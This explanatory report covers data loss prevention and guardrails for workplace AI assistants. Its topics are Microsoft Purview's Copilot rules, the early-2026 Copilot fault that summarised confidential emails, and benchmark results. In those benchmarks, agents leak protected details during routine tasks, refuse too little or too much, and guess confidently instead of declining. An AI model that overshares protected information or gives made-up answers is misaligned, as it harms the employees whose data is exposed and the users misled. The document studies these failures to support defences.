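For the benefits assistant, this leaves both the personnel record and the email to the manager unchecked. An administrator who sets account numbers to "mask" and tests the assistant in a chat window will see masked numbers, and could easily conclude that the assistant can't send unmasked numbers to anyone.

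The company can close this gap in its own software. Before the email tool runs, the software can extract the address, subject and text from the tool call and submit them to the guardrail as ordinary text. Because the detector does badly on short fragments, the software should send the whole email with its field names rather than each value separately.

### Purview's rules for Copilot

Copilot uses each employee's own access rights when it answers their questions. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports security experts' concern about how much those rights cover. Someone may have shared a folder of redundancy plans with the whole company years ago, and nobody noticed because they weren't looking for it, but Copilot can find it in seconds. Purview's DLP rules can keep such material out of Copilot's answers even when the employee has permission to open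 it.

Microsoft documents three kinds of rule:

| What triggers the rule | What Copilot does |
|---|---|
| The typed prompt contains a chosen sensitive information type | Gives no answer and runs no search, internal or external |
| The typed prompt contains a chosen sensitive information type | Answers without searching the web |
| A file or email has a chosen sensitivity label | Answers without using its content, though it may still cite the item |

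Microsoft illustrates its data loss prevention rules for Copilot with a fictional company, Contoso. Contoso blocks prompts that contain Canadian addresses or EU debit card numbers, and it excludes files labeled "Personal" or "Highly Confidential" from Copilot's answers. In April 2026, both kinds of prompt rule were still previews, and only the label rule was generally available. Microsoft (2026) states that administrators have to configure the web-search rule.

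The two prompt rules check only what the employee types. In an example from Office365ITPros, a user enters a Social Security number and asks Copilot whose it is, and Copilot declines to answer. But if a user types "What is Priya's Social Security number?", the prompt contains no number for the rule to match. Whether Copilot reveals the number then depends on the user's permissions and on the label of the file that contains it. If the file has no label, none of the three rules applies, even if the file contains Social Security numbers.

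A company also can't write one rule that requires both a label and a sensitive information type. For example, it can exclude all files marked "Internal" but can't limit the exclusion to those that contain card numbers.

Microsoft's documentation lists further gaps:

- Uploaded files: DLP can't scan a file that an employee uploads into a prompt. Someone whose pasted list of card numbers triggers a block could upload the same list as a spreadsheet.
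- Calendar invites: the label rule doesn't cover them, so the agenda in an invitation to a redundancy meeting stays available to Copilot.
- Older emails: the rule covers only emails sent on or after 1 January 2025.
- Citations: an excluded file can still appear among the sources of an answer. A file called "Closure of Leeds office" gives away its main point in its name.
- Delay: a changed policy can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, which matters if an administrator is trying to contain a leak.

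The April documentation limits the label rule to files in SharePoint Online and OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage services. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, including on an employee's own computer. The schedule slipped more than once, and in June Microsoft (2026) moved the expected completion to the end of that month. The announcement names only those three file types, so the extension may not cover confidential PDFs on local drives.

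The rules also apply to the prebuilt agents in Copilot. Microsoft's page doesn't mention agents that customers build themselves, so a company that builds its own benefits assistant would need to either confirm that the rules cover it or arrange separate protection.

A "Confidential" label without a DLP rule is not enough to keep content out of Copilot. CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes Microsoft documentation stating that content a label excludes from Copilot in certain Office apps remains available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. For material that Copilot should never access, Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends a second control, Restricted Content Discovery, which hides an entire SharePoint site from Copilot whether or not anyone has labelled the individual files.

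### The Copilot fault of January and February 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some emails labelled "Confidential", even at companies that had correctly set up policies to stop Copilot from processing them. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Items in other folders, including the inbox, appear to have stayed protected.

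The inbox's protection may have been less effective than it seems. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* assumes that Copilot could read whole threads in the affected folders. A sent reply often quotes the message it answers, so Copilot might still have been able to read a confidential email there, even if it couldn't read the original in the inbox.

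After the fix arrived, Office365ITPros tested the rule with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny", and it now worked as intended. When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content because of its sensitivity.

The fault became public slowly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem |
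| 3 February | Microsoft issues a service advisory |
| 10 February | Microsoft reports that a fix is rolling out |
| Mid-February | The news site BleepingComputer reports the fault, and other outlets follow |
| 20 February | The fix has reached most affected environments |
| 24 February | Microsoft's next scheduled update, by which it expects to have fixed the fault everywhere |

Hardly anyone outside the affected companies noticed the advisory in its first two weeks. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* suggests that Microsoft's mild wording was one reason. In the first alert, Microsoft described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which could equally mean that the summaries were poor. An administrator skimming service alerts would have had little reason to connect it with a failed DLP policy.

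Microsoft later confirmed to several outlets, including ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*), that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that a user had written and that were in the user's own Drafts and Sent Items in Outlook desktop. In its defence, the company said this "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said that access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but that Copilot's behaviour fell short of what Microsoft intended. Knutsson, a technology columnist who received the same statement for Fox News, quotes its last sentence, which says Microsoft had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

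The defence about access is plausible because Copilot works with the user's own access rights, and the user had written the emails. No outlet reported that this fault had let one employee see another's mail.

The claim that the data protection policies remained intact is harder to accept. According to the advisory, as Windows Central quotes it, Copilot was summarising emails despite their label and the DLP policy the company had configured. The settings may have been intact, but they had no effect in two folders. Such a policy is meant to restrict Copilot's use of material that the employee is already allowed to read, so the absence of unauthorised access doesn't show that the policy worked.

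Suppose a personnel manager has a labelled draft about a colleague's dismissal, which she is allowed to read but her team is not. She asks Copilot to write an update on the week's work to send to the team. Copilot could include the dismissal, and the update wouldn't necessarily carry the draft's label.

According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's incident notices don't give the date the defect entered the software, the number of organisations affected or the number of emails Copilot processed. Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, which some press accounts give as its start date, but it could be older. Microsoft classed the incident as an advisory, which Knutsson notes usually indicates limited scope. CX Today reports that Britain's National Health Service logged the problem after its support portal reposted the alert, but this doesn't show that Copilot summarised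 any confidential NHS email.

Office365ITPros called for a post-incident report explaining whether the defect had always existed or arrived with a later change. If a later change introduced it, a company could have tested its policy thoroughly on the first day and still lost the protection afterwards. Office365ITPros also questioned Microsoft's testing, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items and checking that folder seems easy.

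### How often DLP stops a leak

The Copilot fault shows one way DLP can fail, but not how often it fails in general. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) offers some evidence from a survey of 433 IT and security professionals, published in October. Among respondents whose organisations had experienced data loss, only 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before the data left.

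IT Brew describes the survey's figure as 16% of reported detections, which is a different and more alarming claim. The alliance asked each respondent only about their most significant incident. If a company's DLP stops 99 attempted leaks and misses one, its security manager will probably name the leak that got out. If every company were like this, the survey could show that DLP blocked 0% of the incidents, although it had stopped 99% of the attempts.

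The survey is more useful as evidence about serious incidents. DLP had usually not prevented the loss that a respondent ranked as the worst. IT Brew adds that just over a third of incidents were discovered after the data had left. The sponsor, Jazz, sells a DLP product and advertises it by calling rule-based DLP "broken", so it benefits from a low figure.

Another of the survey's findings depends less on which incident respondents remember. They chose generative AI more often than any other route as a risk for data leaving the company, but only 29% could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to such tools. The other 71% would struggle to tell whether a new DLP rule had any effect.

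Employees also use AI tools the company doesn't control. IT Brew cites a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey of 5,000 adults, in which 32% of people who use AI at work had shared sensitive information with an AI tool without their employer's knowledge. Purview's Copilot rules don't stop someone from pasting a salary list into a private chatbot account, so companies need other DLP tools for that, on the employee's computer or in the browser. TechTarget reports that enterprises have six DLP tools on average, so a company may have to write and maintain the same rule in several places.

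Agents add a further problem because they can connect directly to a data source, Andrew Bales of the research firm Gartner told IT Brew. In the past, a person opened a file, downloaded it and sent it to someone outside, and DLP could check each step. Bales recommends adding controls closer to the data, such as restricting what people and AI systems can reach in SharePoint.

Vendors have begun to sell DLP for this situation. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* describes one such product, from a company unrelated to Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock Data claims that the product infers the purpose of a user's request, compares every agent action with that purpose and company policy, and then alerts the security team, masks data or blocks the action. The company also says the product detects identifying combinations of data that build up over a session.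 For example, a name, a date of birth and a diagnosis may each be harmless in separate tool calls but identify a patient together, so the product is supposed to mask one of them.

A detector that checks each message separately would miss that combination, so the product addresses a real weakness. However, the announcement does not show whether the product works. It gives no rate of misses or false blocks, and its only evidence is statements from the company and two customers, one of them anonymous. Inferring a user's purpose also brings back the uncertainty that checksums and exact matching avoid. The same request for "everything on Priya's absence" could come from an employee preparing a handover or one looking for gossip.

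## How content filtering and data loss prevention differ

Suppose the benefits assistant writes "Priya earns £48,000 a year." A content safety filter scores that sentence as harmless whether it goes to Priya, the payroll office or a curious colleague. DLP should let it reach Priya and payroll but not the colleague. The filter scores a death threat as severe whoever receives it, while DLP doesn't flag the threat because it contains no protected data.

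A content filter checks whether material is harmful to produce or receive, and it can usually decide from the text alone. DLP checks whether specific information may go to a specific person or place. That depends on who is entitled to read it, which the sentence about Priya doesn't show.

| | Content safety filter | Data loss prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this harmful to write or read? | May this information go to this person or place? |
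| Knowledge needed | Definitions and examples of harm | What the company's protected data looks like, how it labels files, who the recipient is |
| Usual action | Block | Block, mask, or leave a file out of the answer |
| Usual owner | The team that runs the agent | Security or compliance |
| Typical false block | A question about cover after a suicide attempt | An employee's own account number |
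| Typical miss | A harmful request in professional jargon | A diagnosis in everyday words |

Different teams often own content filtering and DLP, though this varies between companies, so an employee whose message is blocked may have to find out which team set the rule. The two controls differ more in the knowledge they require. A vendor can define hate speech for thousands of customers at once. Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Build AI Prompt Guardrails* (2025) lists source code, trade secrets and internal documents among the things DLP should recognise, and no vendor knows in advance what a particular company's trade secrets are.

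### Six messages through both layers

The company runs its content filter at the default medium threshold and has three DLP rules. The first blocks prompts that contain a bank account number. The second keeps files labelled "Confidential" out of answers. The third blocks any reply that contains a salary figure from someone else's record. The company had to build the third rule itself because it depends on who is logged in.

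| Message to the benefits assistant | Content filter | DLP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of slurs about a colleague | Blocks | Passes | Correct block |
| "Could you tell me what Priya earns?" | Passes | Passes the question, blocks the reply | Correct block |
| "Please pay my salary into account 4002118765." | Passes | Blocks | False block |
| "I've had thoughts of harming myself. Does the plan cover counselling?" | Passes (would block at the low threshold) | Passes | Correct pass |
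| "Summarise the cycle-to-work guide." (The guide is harmless, but its label says "Confidential".) | Passes | Blocks | False block |
| "Does the plan pay for fertility treatment abroad?" (The documents don't mention it.) | Passes | Passes | The agent may invent an answer |

DLP acts on the question about Priya only if her salary appears in the reply. The rule would miss a reply saying that Priya earns "about a fifth more than you", because it contains no salary figure.

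The two false blocks have different causes. The rule that blocked the cycle-to-work guide worked as written, but somebody had probably started the guide from a confidential template and kept the label. Correcting the label fixes that. The account number block is harder to fix because the rule applies regardless of whose number it is.

Content filtering and data loss prevention would both correctly allow a reply to the fertility question such as "Yes, up to £5,000", because it contains no abuse and no protected data. If the assistant made the answer up, an employee might still book treatment because of it. Only a check on whether the documents support the answer could catch the error.

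### Contextual integrity

The right way to handle both the salary question and the account number depends on who is telling what to whom. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) builds a theory of privacy on this idea. Under the theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting, such as a hospital or a workplace. Older theories had trouble explaining what was wrong with surveillance in public places, where anyone can see the people being watched.

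In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) divides such a norm into five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information passes. Consent is the best-known of these terms. Others include confidentiality, a legal requirement, and a sale.

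Changing one or two of these can reverse the decision. The table uses the company's leave rule, which lets managers see their own team's leave dates but not the reasons.

| The assistant's action | What has changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sends Priya's leave dates to her manager, who has to plan cover | – | Proper |
| Adds the medical reason | Type of information | Improper |
| Sends the manager the leave dates of someone in another team | Subject | Improper |
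| Sends Priya's medical reason to the company doctor, with her consent | Type, recipient and terms | Proper |
| Sends it to the company doctor without asking her | Type and recipient, but not her consent | Improper, unless a law or policy requires it |

This is why calling data "sensitive" isn't enough to determine whether it should be shared. Nissenbaum points out that people don't ask coworkers about their salaries, yet the US tax authority requires them to report their earnings, and neither fact seems strange. Privacy in this sense doesn't conflict with usefulness the way secrecy does, because an appropriate flow of information doesn't reduce privacy.

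Most DLP rules use only part of this information. A pattern for account numbers identifies the type, a rule against external email addresses adds the recipient, and exact matching against personnel records can add the subject. The terms are usually missing because a DLP rule rarely has access to what an employee agreed to or why she supplied her details. Document search can lose further information, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, because systems split documents into chunks, and a chunk may lack the context that made it confidential. For example, a paragraph about "moving the team to Leeds in March" looks harmless without its heading, "Redundancy plan".

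Information can also leak by inference. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest has revealed that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. At a party, a man mentions that he was the first person to confess to that priest. A guest who knows of both remarks can now identify the murderer, although neither remark named him. Preventing this kind of leak requires information about what the recipient already knows, which none of the DLP methods described so far can supply.

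A weakness of the theory that matters to employers is its starting presumption that established norms are right. Nissenbaum concedes that powerful people may have established them for their own benefit. A workplace norm against discussing pay protects Priya from curious colleagues, but it also makes unequal pay harder to notice. Nissenbaum therefore proposes weighing a norm against the interests of those affected, wider ethical values and the purpose of the setting. In medicine, for instance, patients who fear disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, an employee who expects her manager to find out may never ask the assistant about counselling. Somebody at the company has to make these judgements before anyone can turn them into rules.

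### Direct requests for confidential data

A company whose fixed rules capture only part of the context might hope that the model will account for the rest. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce tested this with agents working in the customer databases of two fictional companies. They wrote 240 questions per company that an agent should refuse. A third asked for other customers' private details, a third for internal figures and a third for confidential company knowledge, such as unpublished pricing strategies. GPT-4o judged whether each reply refused or otherwise showed awareness that the information was confidential.

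With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 5 of the 240 questions at the company that sells to other businesses, and four refused none. The researchers then added confidentiality rules to the system prompt. These are the results for five of the models when they had to answer in a single turn:

| Model | Refused, ordinary prompt | Refused, with confidentiality rules | Score on legitimate tasks, before and after |
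|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62.9% | 8.5%, 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1%, 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 34.2% | 12.2%, 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8%, 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 1.7% | 20.6%, 22.5% |

An agent can fail to refuse a request without leaking anything, for example if it searches for a customer's phone number and can't find it. These agents also did badly on legitimate questions, so they probably failed to retrieve much of the confidential data too. The near-zero figures are therefore better evidence that the models didn't recognise forbidden requests than that they would have disclosed the answer 98% of the time.

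Huang and colleagues conclude that confidentiality often reduces performance, but in single-turn tests only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than one percentage point. The drop was clearer in longer conversations, where seven of the nine models did worse on legitimate tasks. The rules also worked less well there, and GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell from 62.9% to 47.9%. A company that tests its assistant with single questions may therefore overestimate how well its instructions work in longer conversations.

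### Oversharing during ordinary tasks

The assistant can refuse a request for Priya's salary. The medical reason in the manager's email is harder to handle, because the employee's request is legitimate and the assistant has to answer it while leaving out one detail.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 936 tasks of this kind across 11 applications, including email, calendars and Slack. In one, a recruiter asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager about a candidate. The agent finds a background check in the files and includes it in the update. Users never ask for protected information in these tasks, but many of their requests put mild pressure on the agent to include it, for example by calling for a self-contained briefing. A language model proposed a list of information to protect. An item stayed on the list only if a relevant law or policy prohibited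 disclosing it and the model objected to the disclosure in each of three roles, playing people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy.

The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and a framework, the software that runs the model's tool calls. Half of them appear here:

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
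| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked something, so these figures don't show how often agents leak in normal use. Comparisons between agents and between types of information are more useful. On average across the 12 agents, card details leaked in 17.1% of cases and US Social Security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details leaked in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%.

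This result is awkward for anyone relying on DLP to catch the model's mistakes. Patterns and checksums work best on card numbers, which the agents already protected fairly well. They don't catch a sentence revealing that a colleague has booked a trip to a clinic, which is closer to what the agents let through. Adding a card-number rule to the benefits assistant is still worthwhile, but it doesn't solve most of this problem.

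*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over longer stretches of work. Its benchmark, PrivacyBench, has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails and notes arriving between tasks. Each secret has a hidden list of the people allowed to know it, and every task can be completed without revealing the secrets to anyone else. Six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. Repetition explains most of the gap. An agent that avoids leaks in 89.5% of tasks would get through six independent tasks without a leak about 51% of the time (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51).

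Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks occurred in tasks that the agent otherwise completed. The user gets what she wanted, so a company can't rely on user complaints to find these leaks.

Some disclosures contained no protected detail. In one case, an agent described someone's situation as "medical hardship" to a hospital that was owed money. The phrase is vague, but it was enough to reveal the condition because the hospital could look up the person's clinical records. The party guest in Gavison's example made the same kind of inference.

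### Privacy instructions and planning

Telling the agent to respect privacy helps less here than it did with direct requests. When Staab and colleagues tried this with three models, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit in 125 simulated office scenarios, in which each agent had to pass on some facts and withhold others. GPT-5 leaked in 27.8% of scenarios without an instruction to withhold sensitive information and in 21.3% with one, but the instruction also reduced the share of necessary facts it passed on from 93% to 81%.

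Users can unintentionally make an agent leak more sensitive information. When Fu and colleagues added instructions that listed relevant sources without screening them for sensitive content, GPT-5's leak rate nearly doubled, and the model passed on less of what the recipient needed. An employee gives this kind of instruction when she tells the benefits assistant to "check my absence record and my emails with HR" before it writes to her manager.

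PrivacyFlow, the defence that Staab and colleagues propose, has the model plan before it acts. The model lists what each recipient would receive, estimates what that person already knows and could work out, and then carries out the plan, trims it, blocks it or consults the user. This raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share rose from 52.9% to 75.1% with little loss of usefulness, although each sequence took almost four times as long. Privacy improved more with DeepSeek V3.2, but the model did its tasks noticeably less well.

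Consulting the user helped further, but some models did it too often. Gemini 3.1 Pro consulted the user in about a quarter of tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so in 89%. Another language model played the user and approved nearly everything, so the experiment can't show whether real employees would read the question before clicking "yes". Nothing outside the model enforces the approved plan, so a company would still need to check tool calls for data that must never leave the company.

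### Whether newer models do better

Some newer models protect confidential information much better than their predecessors. In *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work for different users and interact with one another, attacks on privacy succeeded against Claude Opus 4.1 in 23 of 106 attempts and against the later Opus 4.7 in none. With a different model as judge, the counts were 27 and 3. But a model that resists attackers may still include confidential details in a routine email, since leaving them out is a different skill.

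In the office scenarios of Fu and colleagues, GPT-5 leaked information in 27.8% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 21.3%. The difference is about eight scenarios and could be chance, but it gives no sign that the newer model leaks less. GPT-5 also passed on more of the facts the recipient needed. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest leak rate, 15.8%, but conveyed only about half of those facts, so a low leak rate can simply mean that an agent shares little.

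Whether Gemini 3.8 Flash leaks more than Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on the test. Flash is newer but belongs to a lighter product line. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, it leaked more than 3.1 Pro and came last of all 12 agents. In those by Staab and colleagues, it leaked less than 3.1 Pro and had the best record of the six models without added defences. The two teams used different tasks and judges, and Gemini models wrote and judged PrivacyBench, which may have favoured Gemini models.

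The nine models in CRMArena-Pro date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their near-zero refusal rates shouldn't be taken to describe current agents. The best recent evidence is that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra leak far less than their current rivals on the same tasks, but still fail on a third or more of a deliberately difficult set. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks under one framework and 43.6% under another, so a company that changes the software around its model needs to repeat its privacy tests even if the model stays the same.

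## Detecting a question the agent should decline

As the question about fertility treatment abroad showed, content filters and DLP don't stop the benefits assistant from inventing an answer. They also don't stop it from making a decision that belongs to a manager. To catch these cases, a company needs detectors for reasons to decline other than harm.

### Reasons other than harm

| Reason | A question to the benefits assistant | Detector that can find it |
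|---|---|---|
| Outside scope | "Which of these two flats should I rent?" | Scope or denied-topic classifier |
| No authority to decide | "Can you approve my leave for August?" | Check of the planned tool call |
| User not entitled | "What does Priya earn?" | Entitlement lookup |
| Sources silent | "Does the plan pay for fertility treatment abroad?" | Sufficiency test, groundedness check |
| Sources contradictory | "How long is paternity leave?" (The handbook says two weeks, a notice says four.) | Sufficiency test |
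| Question ambiguous | "When does my cover end?" (She has health, dental and life cover.) | Sufficiency test |
| False premise | "How do I claim the gym allowance?" (There isn't one.) | Sufficiency test, groundedness check |

Declining can be as mild as asking a clarifying question, such as "Which cover do you mean?" The assistant can also have more than one reason to decline. For example, if a colleague asks it to approve Priya's leave, the colleague has no right to see her record, and the assistant has no authority to approve anything.

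No single detector covers every reason for declining in the table, because the reasons depend on different facts. Scope depends on what the company built the assistant for, entitlement depends on who is asking, and whether the sources lack an answer depends on what the search returned.

### What each detector takes in and gives out

| Detector | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope or denied-topic classifier | The message; descriptions of topics | Whether the message matches a topic |
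| Entitlement lookup | The user's identity from the login; the record or file wanted | Allowed or not |
| Sufficiency test | The question; the retrieved passages | Whether the passages contain an answer |
| Groundedness check | The draft answer; the passages | Whether the passages support the draft |
| Confidence threshold | The question; the proposed answer | An estimated chance that the answer is right, and whether it exceeds a limit |
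| Automated reasoning check | The draft answer; logical rules | Whether the answer breaks a rule |
| Task check | The conversation; the planned tool call | Whether the call fits the task |

A denied-topic classifier catches only questions on subjects that somebody thought to forbid. If the company has forbidden legal, medical and tax advice, the question about the two flats gets through. With a scope classifier, the company describes what the assistant covers, and the classifier flags everything else. This catches the question about the flats, but it may also stop a question about a benefit that the company introduced last week and hasn't added to the description.

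For personnel records, the entitlement lookup can compare employee numbers, as described earlier. A document search can apply the same limit by returning only what the user may read. *PAGE-RAG* (2026), a design for answering questions about long documents, follows this principle by answering from the evidence available to the current user and refusing if that evidence is insufficient. The drawback is that the agent may not be able to distinguish a record the user isn't allowed to read from one that doesn't exist. If the search hides Priya's record from a colleague, the agent finds no salary and correctly declines to answer, but it may wrongly explain that the company has no record of the salary.

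A sufficiency test needs only the question and the passages, so it can run before the model writes anything, while a groundedness check also needs a draft. *SURE-RAG* (2026) combines them in a detector that takes the question, the draft and the passages and returns one of three labels: supported, refuted or insufficient. The agent can often use the same passages to correct a refuted draft, but not when the passages are insufficient.

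Both kinds of check exist because a relevant passage can still fail to answer the question. For example, a document search will rank a page headed "Fertility treatment" near the top for a question about treatment abroad, even if the page covers only British clinics.

AWS lets customers write the rules for an automated reasoning check in ordinary language. If a rule bars employees from taking a sabbatical in their first year, the check can reject a reply that offers one to an employee who joined in March, provided the check also receives her start date.

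*Keeping Agents on Track* (katelynrothney, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, describes Microsoft's task adherence control, which reads the conversation and the planned tool calls before they run. It returns true or false, with a reason if it finds a mismatch, and the developer's software then logs the call, blocks it or asks a person. This is a weak defence against an employee who asks the assistant to approve her own leave, because the planned call does exactly what she requested. The control can flag the call only if the employer's instructions to the assistant reserve approvals for managers. A fixed rule that denies the assistant access to the approval tool is simpler and more reliable.

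### Grounded answers that are wrong for the person asking

An employee in the Dublin office asks how much parental leave she can take. The search returns the British policy, the assistant reports its figure accurately, and the groundedness check passes the reply. The reply is wrong for her because the company has a separate policy for Ireland. The check compares the reply with the retrieved policy, as designed, but nothing in its input shows where she works.

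Outdated and inaccurate documents cause the same problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions. A groundedness check detects only conflicts with the supplied text, so an answer copied faithfully from a withdrawn policy passes.

Sufficiency tests share this limit by design. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain a plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one. The definition allows incorrect answers because a test that runs while the agent is working has no correct answer to compare the passages with.

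Sometimes only the user knows the missing fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Nobody could identify that error from the question and answer alone.

The company can fix the Dublin case by adding facts from the login to the question before the search and the checks run. "How much parental leave can I take?" becomes "How much parental leave can a full-time employee in Ireland who joined in 2024 take?", and the British policy is no longer enough to answer it. Removing withdrawn policies from the search index prevents many of the outdated answers. Neither measure helps if the current policy contains a mistake.

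### How sure the agent should be before it answers

A confidence threshold needs a number, and the cost of a wrong answer determines it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is between 0 and 1. If the agent's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Answering pays when this is more than 0. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives

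p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0,

and the left side simplifies to p − t. The agent should therefore answer only when p exceeds t.

A wrong answer loses 3 points when t = 0.75 and 9 points when t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating this rule in the instructions of AI benchmarks. They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.

A company would normally set the threshold, t, according to how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, then t = c/(1 + c). A wrong answer about canteen hours might do as much harm as a right one does good, so the assistant should answer if it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer about cover for an operation does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 95% sure. A single threshold would be too strict for the canteen question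 or too lax for the operation question.

The rule also assumes that declining is worth nothing either way. In practice its value depends on what the employee gets instead. Take a penalty of 3:

- If the assistant hands her question to a person who answers it the next day, and that is worth half a point, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875.
- If she gets a useless message that wastes her time, and that costs 0.2 points, the threshold falls to 0.70.

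The better the alternative, the more often an agent should decline.

All of this requires a reliable estimate of p, and models' own estimates are poor. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave the maximum confidence rating in more than 73% of cases, although their accuracy was between 40% and 69%. A threshold of 0.9 on such ratings would stop very few answers. The company has to grade a sample of answers to measure how often the assistant is right when its stated confidence is 90%.

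Asking a model repeatedly gives another estimate of whether its answer is correct. For open models, Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question, then had the model judge several times whether its answer was correct. This was too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each.

### Answer rate and accuracy

Suppose two agents receive the same 1,000 questions. Agent A answers all of them and gets 850 right. Agent B would give the same answers, but it declines 150 questions, of which A gets 110 wrong and 40 right.

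| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 850 | 810 |
| Wrong answers | 150 | 40 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 85% | 95.3% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 850 | 810 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | 400 | 690 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 9 | −500 | 450 |

B gives up 40 right answers to avoid 110 wrong ones, which is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer loses more than 40/110, or about 0.36, points. B gains because it mostly declines questions it would have answered wrong. If it had declined 150 questions at random, it would have avoided only about 23 errors, and its accuracy would have stayed at about 85%.

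An evaluation needs to report both the agent's accuracy on the questions it answers and the percentage of questions it answers, because an agent can reach nearly perfect accuracy by answering only the easiest questions and a 100% answer rate by guessing.

Current models differ in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score deducts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining, which is the answering rule with t = 0.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%, and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers the rest. If a wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about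 2.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. The figures for Fable 5.1 imply a rate of about 69%, which doesn't mean that 69% of its answers are false. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 57% accuracy and a net score of 20 on an earlier set of questions, which implies a rate of about 86%. The newer set leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 aren't directly comparable.

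The benchmark tests memory, but the benefits assistant should answer from documents. A model that rarely guesses from memory may still answer from a passage that lacks the necessary information.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with a model's first stage of training, in which it learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and it may see many of them just once. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

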